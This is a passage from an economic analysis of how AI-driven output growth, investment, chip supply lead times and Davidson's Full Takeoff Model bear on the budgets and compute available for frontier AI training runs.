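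The missing growth matters much less for training budgets than its size suggests, because developers pay for chips in dollars and adjusting output for quality doesn't give them more dollars to spend. Timothy Taylor makes the related point in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) that GDP already includes the money spent on AI computation. The price of AI at a given quality fell because chips and algorithms improved. The growth identity for effective compute already includes these improvements as H and A, so adding them to output Y would count them twice.

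Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that official data poorly reflect changes in service quality and business processes. For example, a hospital that uses AI to make fewer mistakes may produce something valuable that GDP doesn't record. Improvements like this could eventually support more spending on AI, but only once someone pays for them.

### Forecasts for the next decade

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which puts the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at about 0.7% over ten years. His method is to multiply the share of the economy's work that AI takes over or assists by the average saving on that work:

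0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

AI could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by their value. Within ten years, companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools found average savings of 27% on labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 15%.

The multiplication is sound as a first approximation, but the inputs describe the AI of a few years ago. Carollo and colleagues note that models can now complete much longer software tasks. If companies used AI for the full 20% of tasks at the same saving, the gain would be 3%, or 6% if the saving also doubled. The method also assumes that AI makes existing work cheaper, so it leaves out any gains from faster research.

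*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an OECD paper, uses a similar method but assumes faster adoption and larger savings. It forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States. The executives in Yotzov's survey expect a similar gain of just under half a point a year. All of these gains are tiny compared with the 30% annual growth in GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the economy.

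### Inferring productivity from investment

Wachter and Wachter reach a much higher estimate by asking what would have to be true for current AI investment to pay off. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was just enough to maintain a capital stock of $620 billion. The same companies have spent, or are likely to spend, $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.

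In their model, a company whose productivity doubles wants twice as much capital. The size of the productivity gain, g, therefore follows from total investment I, the initial capital stock K and the yearly loss of value d:

g = (I/K + 1 − d)/(1 + 3d) = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

If productivity rose by less than this factor of 2.7, the companies would lose money on the investment. The gain applies only to the AI sector, which made up about 3% of the economy beforehand. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the gain would raise GDP by 5.4% by 2030, or about 0.8 percentage points a year.

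They also give scenarios in which GDP rises by 19.7% or 58.2%. These require one or two further productivity jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance of occurring. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the investment data do not directly support the two larger scenarios.

The factor of 2.7 rests largely on forecasts. Three quarters of the investment behind it falls in 2026 and 2027, and no company had issued formal guidance for 2027. The same calculation gives a factor of only 1.4 with the money the companies had spent by the end of 2025, and 2.0 with investment up to 2026. Some of this increase is expected, because new data centres take time to build. But the estimate rises whenever companies announce larger plans, whether or not AI has become more useful.

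Wachter and Wachter say explicitly that they measure what managers believe. Many managers can make the same mistake, as they did when telecommunications companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Even if managers judge the technology correctly, competition could lead them to invest too much. If each company spends in the hope of winning most of the market, their combined spending will exceed what the market can repay.

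To address the second problem, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive. The implied gain ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the companies' plans are ambitious even individually, but a company that overestimates its market share would produce the same numbers. The investment is good evidence that well-informed people expect large profits from AI, but much weaker evidence that GDP will rise, because a company can also profit by taking business from others, and the model holds the rest of the economy's output fixed.

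### What the estimates add to the ceiling

The table applies each estimate to today's ceiling of $310 billion. The last column shows how long effective compute would take to grow by the same factor as the ceiling, at Cotra's rate of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year.

| Estimate | Increase in output | Increase in the ceiling | Equivalent AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, construction only | 0.3% | $0.9 billion | 2 days |
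| Furman, with the stock market boom | 0.6% | $1.9 billion | 4 days |
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 0.7% | $2.2 billion | 5 days |
| OECD economists, over ten years | 2.5–6.2% | $8–19 billion | 2–6 weeks |
| Wachter and Wachter by 2030, no further jumps | 5.4% | $17 billion | 5 weeks |
| The same, one further jump | 19.7% | $61 billion | 4 months |
| The same, two further jumps | 58.2% | $180 billion | 10 months |

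The Acemoglu and OECD rows count a gain in TFP as an equal gain in output. If companies also expanded their capital in step with output, the output gains would be about 50% larger. Furman's spending figures imply a GDP closer to $34 trillion than $31 trillion, which would make every dollar amount about 8% larger. Neither correction changes the result much. Apart from the two scenarios with further jumps, no forecast here raises the ceiling by more than a few weeks' worth of AI progress.

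### Growing on revenue instead of GDP

Training budgets can keep growing for years even if the low forecasts are right, because the most expensive run, at an amortised cost of about $400 million, is still far below the ceiling. A developer can pay for a larger run out of its own revenue, use the better model to attract more revenue, and repeat. This firm-level loop raises the share of output that goes to training, s. It works even if output doesn't grow, because customers may be paying for AI with money they used to spend on other software or on wages.

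AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to make large training budgets realistic. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That equals about 0.3% of US GDP, although many of the customers are abroad. A $400 million training run would cost 0.4% of a year's revenue at that rate, and buying all the hardware for the run, at around $8 billion, would cost 8%.

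However, developers spend much of that revenue on running models for customers. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that developers' profit margins on this service, before research and other overheads, are positive but modest. Investors and lenders therefore still pay for much of the expansion, expecting future revenue.

Investors' expectations for AI revenue are high. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the five companies add about $1.05 trillion of AI capital. The model assumes this capital must return 15% a year and loses 25% of its value annually, so it has to earn about $420 billion a year after running costs. The two developers' total revenue is less than a quarter of that, though the five companies also sell their own AI services. Investors appear ready to fund even more. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the buildout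 will average 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. If revenue disappoints investors, training budgets could stop growing long before GDP becomes the limit.

If revenue keeps growing, the firm-level loop can raise spending to the ceiling, but not far beyond it. Cotra assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run. On that assumption, a company that spent all its revenue on the project would need revenue of 5% of GDP to afford a run costing 1% of GDP. That is about $1.55 trillion a year, 2.5 times what all software contributes to GDP today. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue now would have to grow 31-fold, or double about five times. If it could spend only half its revenue on the project, it would need revenue of 10% of GDP.

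AI revenue of $1.55 trillion a year would be hard to earn without a visible effect on the economy. Customers would pay that only if AI saved or earned them at least as much. But total output would rise by a similar amount only if displaced workers found equally productive jobs.

Past that point, the developer would need too large a share of the economy. A run costing 10% of GDP would require revenue equal to half of GDP, even if every dollar went into the project. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit compute growth. The firm-level loop could therefore raise spending by 2.9 orders of magnitude, from today's $400 million to the ceiling, but it could hardly add another order of magnitude unless economic output grew as well.

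## From higher output to more training compute

An economy that produces more can spend more on training AI, but companies must first make the chips, build data centers to house them and supply the electricity. These steps take years, so the compute available at any time reflects investments made when the economy was smaller.

### From saving to a training run

Only a small part of extra output goes to AI chips and data centres. The world saves about 27% of its output, according to *GATE* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's simulation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of gross world product. If both shares stayed the same, an extra dollar of world output would add about 27 cents to saving, of which slightly less than one cent would go to AI infrastructure. But the AI share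 can change quickly because lenders respond to expected profits.

Anthropic's expansion shows how savings become compute. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and about $15.2 billion to companies building five data centres. They release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion of it, or about 70%, by summer 2027, some 20 months after the announcement.

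The table gives a typical lead time for each physical stage. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI's analysis of how lead times could slow compute growth. The cloud company CoreWeave reported the installation time in 2025, and the limit on training time comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

| Stage | Time needed | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
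| Buying chips from existing factories | About 6 months | At once, if the factories have spare capacity |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years | At once, but new tools take 12–18 months to arrive |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years, including permits | At once |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | At once, alongside the chip order |
| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years | At once, alongside the data centre |
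| Installing the chips | Weeks to 3 months | When chips, building and power are ready |
| Training the model | Months, probably a year at most | After installation |

Companies can make chips and construct buildings and power plants at the same time, so the slowest of these determines the total time. If existing factories can supply the chips, the slowest is usually the building or its power supply. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in only 122 days, and Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and a colleague found several companies planning to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power in under two years. For a typical site, Epoch AI allows 150 days just to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network after the roof is complete and before operation begins.

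If chips and power are available, money committed today could produce a new model in about one and a half to three years. If chip factories are full and need upgrading, the process takes at least two and a half years, and if the industry needs a new factory, it takes four and a half to six. The estimate for a new factory is uncertain. *GATE* cites a study of 635 factory projects that found only 1.6 to 2.2 years between the start of construction and production, depending on the region, but those figures exclude permits and other preparation.

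These delays matter little when the economy grows slowly, but they hold back the feedback loop most when it would otherwise be strongest. Suppose developers order compute in proportion to today's output and can use it three years later. At 3% annual growth, output will be only 9% higher by then. At 30% growth, it will be 2.2 times as high, so the training run will be 0.34 OOM smaller than one in proportion to output at that time. With a five-year delay, the gap is 0.57 OOM.

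Developers can reduce the gap by ordering compute for the economy they expect, but they risk being wrong. As Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains, AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have. Buying too much erodes their margins, and buying too little drives customers to competitors.

Lead times also lengthen as projects grow. A developer that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately, whereas $300 billion of compute might require new chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, and expects investors to wait for the results of one expansion before they pay for the next. Its best guess is that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The forecast depends on cautious investors as well as slow construction, but Anthropic's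 lenders were not especially cautious, arranging much of their financing before the company's revenue jumped in 2026.

### More dollars for the same chips

The spending ceiling is set in dollars, and the compute those dollars buy depends on the price of chips. Suppose factories can make at most a million AI chips this year and every buyer's budget doubles. The buyers bid the price up until it doubles and buy the same million chips. In the growth identity for effective compute, the dollars spent on a run (D) have doubled and computation per dollar (H) has halved, so their product hasn't changed.

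In practice, higher prices bring out some extra supply. If a 1% higher price leads manufacturers to sell ε% more chips, doubling all budgets multiplies the compute bought by

2^(ε/(1 + ε))

If ε is zero, buyers get no extra compute. If it is one, they get 41% more compute at a 41% higher price, and if it is three, they get 68% more. Over a few months ε is probably close to zero, because factories already running at capacity cannot produce much more. Over five years it should be far higher, since high prices give manufacturers a reason to build factories and the profits to pay for them.

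The market shows signs of this. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI attributes the rise mainly to purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI.

A single developer can still get more compute from a fixed supply by outbidding others. This works when its revenue grows as a share of the economy, but much less well when the whole economy grows, because its rivals then have more money too. A higher budget ceiling caused by economic growth therefore adds little training compute unless more chips are made.

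### A stock that wears out and has many users

Compute is a stock of equipment, so part of each year's spending only replaces chips that fail or become obsolete. *GATE* assumes the stock loses 30% of its capacity a year. The figure comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing.

With wear at that rate and constant deliveries, the stock settles at a little over three years' worth of deliveries. If deliveries then doubled permanently, the stock would be 26% larger after one year, 45% larger after two and 78% larger after five. The stock responds much faster today because most of it is new. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When deliveries grow that quickly, the stock contains only about ten months' worth of them, and doubling deliveries relative to their trend would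 put the stock 70% above its own trend within a year.

By the same arithmetic, compute can keep growing for a while after spending stops growing. If deliveries stayed at today's level, the stock would still roughly quadruple, or gain 0.6 OOM, before chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. Cheaper chips would add to this, though they improve only new purchases, while better algorithms improve the whole stock at once.

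The largest training run uses a small part of the stock. *GATE*'s starting values for 2025 put the largest run so far at 5 × 10^25 operations and the computation available for running AI in a year at 10^28, which is 200 times as much. Ownership is also spread out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media, and models for images, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

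Each company also has to divide its chips among training, experiments that lead to better algorithms, and serving customers, which brings in revenue. In April 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's capacity was falling short of demand and that paying customers were facing usage limits and outages. Putting more chips into training would have made the shortage worse.

Compute that serves users can partly replace training compute, because a model often performs better when it works on a problem for longer. *GATE* expresses this as

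C = T × r^(1/m)

Here T is the size of the training run, r is how much extra computation the model uses when it runs, and C is the size of the run that would be equally capable without the extra computation. With m at its default value of 2, a model trained with 10^30 operations that uses 100 times as much computation per task performs like one trained with 10^31. Substituting extra computation per task for training works only over a few orders of magnitude, and users pay the extra running cost on every task, while a developer pays for training once.

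### The price of expanding quickly

*GATE* represents the difficulty of expanding supply with an adjustment cost, the extra cost of building up a capital stock quickly. Total annual spending on compute, I, is

I = Q/(χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × N × H/Q)^χ − 1]

Q is the stock of compute, and H is the amount of compute a dollar buys at the ordinary price, so replacing the stock at that price would cost Q/H. N is the value of the compute added each year, also at the ordinary price, so N × H/Q is the yearly addition as a fraction of the stock. The timescale a (two years by default) determines how fast the stock can grow before costs climb, and the exponent χ (four by default) determines how steeply they climb after that.

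Take a stock that would cost $1 trillion to replace, and suppose the industry adds compute at a rate of 50% of the stock a year. The cost, in trillions of dollars, is

[(1 + 2 × 0.5)^4 − 1]/8 = 15/8 ≈ 1.9

Compute worth $0.5 trillion costs $1.9 trillion, or 3.75 times the ordinary price. If the industry instead adds 100% of the stock a year, the cost is

[(1 + 2 × 1)^4 − 1]/8 = 80/8 = 10

The faster expansion adds twice as much new compute as the slower one but now costs more than five times as much, with compute at ten times its ordinary price. After 30% annual wear, the compute stock grows by 20% a year under the slower expansion and 70% under the faster one. If an industry expanding at the slower rate doubled its spending, it would get only 36% more new compute.

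The default values look too pessimistic for the buildout so far. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that speed, the formula gives a cost of about twelve times the ordinary price, far more than the recent 30% rise in rental prices would suggest. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can observe the ordinary price and scarcity may already have raised chip prices before the recent rise. But the evidence for the defaults is thin. The timescale is based on how long it takes to build a chip factory, and the exponent reflects a judgement that AI chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital.

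The formula may instead be too optimistic about very fast expansions. Under the formula, a buyer with enough money can expand at any speed, but a factory takes years to start production no matter how much its owner spends. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* does not explicitly model processes like this, where some steps must wait for others.

### How fast companies have been building

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The record rose from the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is annual growth of 3.3-fold in computing capacity and 2.3-fold in power capacity. Computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do roughly 40% more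 computation with the same power each year. By November 2026 the largest site could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average.

The seven-month figure is uncertain because it rests on only ten record-holding observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, estimated annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Growth may also be uneven. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027, but thought new sites would restore the trend by early 2028.

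Fast growth does not prove that delays are short. If a data centre takes two years to build, developers can still keep to the seven-month trend by starting projects eleven times the size of the current record. But they have to commit the money two years before the capacity is available, without knowing whether anyone will need it. The trend therefore shows that companies have been willing to plan far ahead, and that neither chips nor power has yet stopped them.

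Much of the growth also came from taking chips, electricity and construction workers from the rest of a large economy, which was possible because AI needed so few of them at first. These resources get harder to obtain as AI's share of them rises. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's AI compute tripled, which was possible because OpenAI started with a small share. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if two leading developers hold 20% of the world's AI compute and these growth rates continue, they will hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total.

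Announced plans overstate how much capacity is coming. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power. Only a quarter of the planned power would then be used.

Companies are also running short of their own cash to invest. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by the five largest spenders would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The Bank of England warned in November that the scale of borrowing for AI was making the financial system more vulnerable. It estimated that large technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)).

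### What a government could buy quickly

A national project would be the clearest test of how much compute money can buy quickly. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if the United States spent 0.8% of GDP a year on one, or $244 billion, about the share of GDP that Apollo took at its peak, it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That run would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

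The run would need the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips for 100 days, and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI did not expect power to be the main obstacle. Companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. Installing enough generators would cost only about $8 billion.

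Most of the gain would come from combining the country's compute, which alone would bring progress forward by about a year. The project's budget was close to what Nvidia was already on course to earn from American buyers, so the government would largely be redirecting chips that factories were going to make anyway. The estimate leaves out the price rises that such a large buyer would cause and the smaller trial runs that developers need before a run of this size.

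The example also shows how loosely a ceiling in dollars limits compute. Three years of the budget come to about $730 billion, more than twice the present ceiling of $310 billion. But if the hardware it buys lasts four years, using it for 100 days costs only about $50 billion, well below the ceiling. The hard part is having all the chips available at the same time. Private spending worldwide has since grown to about four times the project's annual budget, but many companies share the resulting compute.

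Pooling existing compute can enlarge training runs only once. After that, larger runs require making more chips, and the cost becomes large even for the world economy. Epoch AI calculates that for compute to keep quadrupling each year, investment would have to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. If investment starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles each year, it reaches $8 trillion in 2030, about 6% of gross world product at ordinary growth rates. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

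## The Full Takeoff Model

Whether AI speeds up growth soon enough to pay for larger training runs depends on how quickly each step of the feedback loop responds to the others. The Full Takeoff Model simulates these steps together. Tom Davidson built it at Open Philanthropy by extending Cotra's Bio Anchors, and Epoch AI wrote the code. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%.

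A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely. It includes a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak, but not the physical repair. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if the change would be profitable for firms, they could make it within a year, and there is enough computation to replace everyone doing the task. These milestones describe what AI could do, whether or not firms have adopted it.

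Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, full automation would need a training run of 10^36 FLOP and automating 20% of tasks would need 10^32. He calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap, and thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

### One step of the simulation

In each time step, the model goes through the same sequence:

1. It multiplies spending on the largest training run by computation per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency, which gives the run's effective compute.
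2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do.
3. AI takes over those tasks if there is enough computation to run it, and people move immediately to the remaining tasks.
4. Automation raises GWP. It also speeds up research on chips and algorithms.
5. A share of the larger GWP pays for the next training run, which also benefits from the better chips and algorithms.

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three production functions of the same type determine the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines physical capital, human labour and AI labour.

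For goods and services, one can write the function in simplified form as

GWP = TFP × [a × K^r + (1 − a) × N^r]^(1/r)

K is physical capital, N is the cognitive work that people and AI do together, a is the weight on capital, and r is a negative number that makes capital and cognitive work hard to substitute for each other. Because r is negative, the term with N disappears when cognitive work becomes unlimited, and output depends only on capital. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour with no extra capital would raise GWP about sixfold. The full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the limit at about fourfold. For hardware research, Davidson guesses a limit of about a hundredfold, so the model lets AI speed up research far more than ordinary production.

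N follows the task formula for automation. If AI does a share b of cognitive tasks, and capital is not a limit, output rises by a factor between

1/(1 − b) and 1/(1 − b)^3

The lower value assumes AI only matches what people used to produce on each automated task, and the upper value assumes unlimited AI labour. The exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the exponent would be about 1.4, and automating half of all tasks would multiply output by at most 2.7 instead of 8.

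Training spending, D, is

D = GWP × c × f

The share of GWP that the world spends on AI compute is c, and the fraction of that compute used for the largest run is f. Each can rise to about 10%, so the most expensive run can cost up to 1% of GWP. An f of 10% could mean using 30% of the world's AI chips for four months. Davidson based the limit on c on the roughly 60% of output that goes to wages, then reduced it sharply, partly because AI labour might earn less than human labour does now. One passage of the full report still has an older maximum of 30% for c, which would allow a run costing 3% of GWP.

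Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP was about 0.25% of GWP. Davidson's ceiling is therefore four times as high, or 0.6 OOM, even if AI has no effect on growth. But his simulations usually reach full automation before training spending reaches the ceiling. Economic growth matters in his model mainly because D is proportional to GWP even when spending is far below the ceiling. If GWP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, training spending also grows four percentage points faster. In Cotra's model, faster growth has no such effect until spending reaches the ceiling.

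The table shows how much automation could add to the training budget through higher output. The middle column uses the spacing of tasks in the model's code.

| Cognitive tasks automated | Training run needed (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Output | Increase in training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10^32 | 1.25–1.95 times | 0.10–0.29 OOM |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 2–8 times | 0.30–0.90 OOM |
| 75% | 10^34.9 | 4–64 times | 0.60–1.81 OOM |

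The upper values for 50% and 75% are possible only if physical capital also grows. Going from 20% to 50% of tasks takes 1.7 OOMs more effective compute, and the extra output provides only 0.2 to 0.6 OOM of that. The rest has to come from better algorithms, cheaper computation and a larger share of output spent on training.

### When investment accelerates

The model has a "wake-up" point after which investment in AI grows faster. Davidson sets it at when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which he equates with about $3 trillion of economic value a year. He thought governments and companies would probably respond to impressive demonstrations, and at the latest once AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year.

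After wake-up, the human labour and capital devoted to hardware research grow at about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour devoted to software research grows at 25% instead of 20%. World spending on AI compute doubles about every three years. The fraction of compute used in the largest training run rises quickly until it reaches its maximum, though Davidson's documents give different rates for this, about a doubling or a tripling each year.

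The *Takeoff speeds report* calls these growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For compute growth, the comparisons include Second World War munitions production, which mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year, and the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, which grew at 14% to 29%. Davidson chose 22% and said he would be surprised by anything above 40%. He thought chip production would be harder to scale up than munitions production because factories that make other things can't easily switch to advanced chips.

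Research spending affects progress more slowly. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative hardware research leads to about five doublings of computation per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research leads to about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. But a sudden increase in annual spending changes the cumulative total only gradually. If growth in annual hardware research spending jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

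The model leaves out any rise in chip prices caused by higher demand, so faster GWP growth leads to proportionally more computation. This simplification favours the economic loop. Davidson did include delays in bringing new chip designs into production, and AI could plausibly help factories produce more. But if GWP grows faster than the chip industry can expand, part of the extra money will only raise prices.

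### Results for takeoff and timelines

Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would last without any help from AI. Using a larger fraction of existing chips could cover one of the four OOMs, and the remaining three would take about eight years at 0.4 OOM a year. The full simulation includes more obstacles. In it, takeoff lasts about 12 years with human investment alone and about five years when AI also automates research and production.

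To account for uncertainty, Davidson and Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The median takeoff time fell to about three years, with 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years. It fell partly because samples in which full automation needs little compute cannot have a large gap, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. It also fell because some samples make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

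These results depend heavily on how much compute full automation requires. With a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, median takeoff lasts only 1.7 years, and the median date for full automation is late 2033.

With Davidson's main assumptions, the median date is 2043, compared with 2053 when he uses the same compute requirements in Cotra's model. The uncertainty is again very large, with a fifth of the simulations reaching full automation before 2033 and at least a tenth not reaching it this century. The online description of the model gives slightly later medians, 2045 for the date and 3.6 years for takeoff.

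Cotra's median was about 2050. The later date of 2053 probably reflects a harder target, since Davidson assumes that full automation needs ten times as much compute as the transformative AI Cotra was forecasting. At the rates in Cotra's model, a tenfold increase takes three or four years.

Davidson credits three changes for the shift from 2053 to 2043:

- **AI automation.** AI that can do only some tasks speeds up research and raises GWP. This brings full automation forward by about six years in his best-guess scenario.
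- **Higher training spending.** The share of GWP spent on the largest run rises faster and can go higher than in Cotra's model. This is worth about two years, even without AI automation.
- **More computation when running AI.** Letting a model work for longer can make up for a smaller training run. In one test, generating 100 solutions to maths problems and selecting the best improved results as much as a 30-fold larger model. This is worth about five years.

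These effects add up to more than ten years, partly because the model also includes obstacles that Cotra's lacks. They also come from single scenarios, so their sum need not equal the change in the Monte Carlo median.

### How much of the speed-up comes from economic growth

The six years from AI automation reflect the combined effects of faster software research, faster hardware research and higher GWP. A run with automation of the wider economy switched off, but research automation left on, would isolate the effect of GWP. We found no published run of this kind. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lists two Monte Carlo analyses, a comparison of scenarios and an analysis of which parameters matter most, but no run that isolates the effect of GWP. The code is public in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, so researchers could run this test.

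Davidson's growth rates allow a rough estimate. He reports them as median doubling times at several points before full automation, and the table also gives them in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year.

| Years before full automation | GWP | Algorithmic efficiency | Computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years (0.01 OOM) | 2.9 years (0.10 OOM) | 3.1 years (0.10 OOM) |
| 5 | 8.4 years (0.04 OOM) | 2.4 years (0.13 OOM) | 2.7 years (0.11 OOM) |
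| 2 | 2.4 years (0.13 OOM) | 1.2 years (0.25 OOM) | 1.2 years (0.25 OOM) |
| 1 | 0.7 years (0.43 OOM) | 0.2 years (1.51 OOM) | 0.3 years (1.00 OOM) |

GWP contributes the least of these three sources at every date. Its share of their combined growth is 7% ten years before full automation, 13% five years before and 20% two years before, then falls back to 15% as software research accelerates even more. GWP grows very fast only near the end. Five years before full automation, it doubles every 8.4 years, or grows about 9% a year. Two years before, it grows about 33% a year.

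We can use the same figures to estimate how much later full automation would arrive if GWP kept growing at 3%. Five years before full automation, the growth above 3% adds 0.023 OOM a year to effective compute. Everything else adds about 0.35 OOM, assuming that the share of GWP spent on the largest run doubles every three years. Without the extra growth, a year's worth of progress would take about 7% longer. It would take 18% longer two years before full automation and 16% longer one year before. Over the ten years before full automation, these delays add up to a little under a year.

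On this estimate, higher output accounts for about one of the six years that Davidson attributes to AI automation, and faster research for most of the rest.

The estimate could be too low, because a richer economy would also buy more computation for experiments and for running AI workers. It could be too high, because Davidson thinks the GWP growth is too fast. The medians come from different simulations, so they don't describe one consistent future. Still, the true contribution would have to be several times larger to rival research's contribution.

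Two other results support this. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates that effective compute grows by 1.3 OOMs a year during takeoff. Algorithms contribute 0.8, cheaper computation 0.2, and growth in training spending 0.3, which includes both growth in GWP and the rising share of GWP spent on training. None of the seven parameters he found most important for takeoff speed directly controls how much automation raises output. Three of them concern research: the returns to software research, the difficulty of dividing research among more people, and how much the remaining human tasks slow research down.

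### The model's inputs compared with what happened

Davidson set the model's inputs in 2022 and early 2023, when the AI industry was much smaller. Since then, AI spending and algorithmic progress have both outpaced his assumptions, but economic output has not visibly accelerated.

The *Takeoff speeds report* put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion and cited projections of 15-fold growth by 2030. The world now spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but if chips make up even half of the new total, the market has grown 25-fold in about four years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Even after allowing for better chips, that growth was far faster than the 40% a year that Davidson said would surprise him.

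This doesn't prove his long-run figure of 22% is wrong, because he was estimating how fast the world could expand chip production once AI was already a large industry. He noted at the time that AI's faster growth probably came from taking over capacity that used to make other chips.

The cost of the largest training run has also grown faster than he expected, though by a smaller margin. The report starts from Google's PaLM, which cost about $10 million in 2022, and assumes the largest run will cost about $4 billion by 2030. At a constant growth rate, the cost would reach about $200 million in 2026, half of the roughly $400 million that the largest run now costs.

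The model's largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which Davidson, following Cotra, assumed would double every 2.5 years, or grow by 0.12 OOM a year. Epoch AI later estimated that it triples every year, or grows by 0.48 OOM. Davidson knew that most measurements showed doublings every one to two years, but he chose a cautious figure because progress towards full automation might be slower than progress on particular benchmarks. He estimated that assuming faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years. It would also reduce the relative importance of economic growth.

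His figure for hardware has held up best. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which means a doubling every 2.6 years, close to the three-year doubling time he expected before progress accelerated. But the model leaves out price rises caused by demand, such as the one in early 2026.

The most revealing difference is that investment took off long before AI produced anything close to the $3 trillion a year that Davidson associates with the wake-up threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026. Revenue is an imperfect test, because AI may be able to do much more work than customers currently pay for. Investors responded to the output they expected, as Davidson thought they might, and a model with one fixed threshold cannot represent this well.

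### Criticisms and replies

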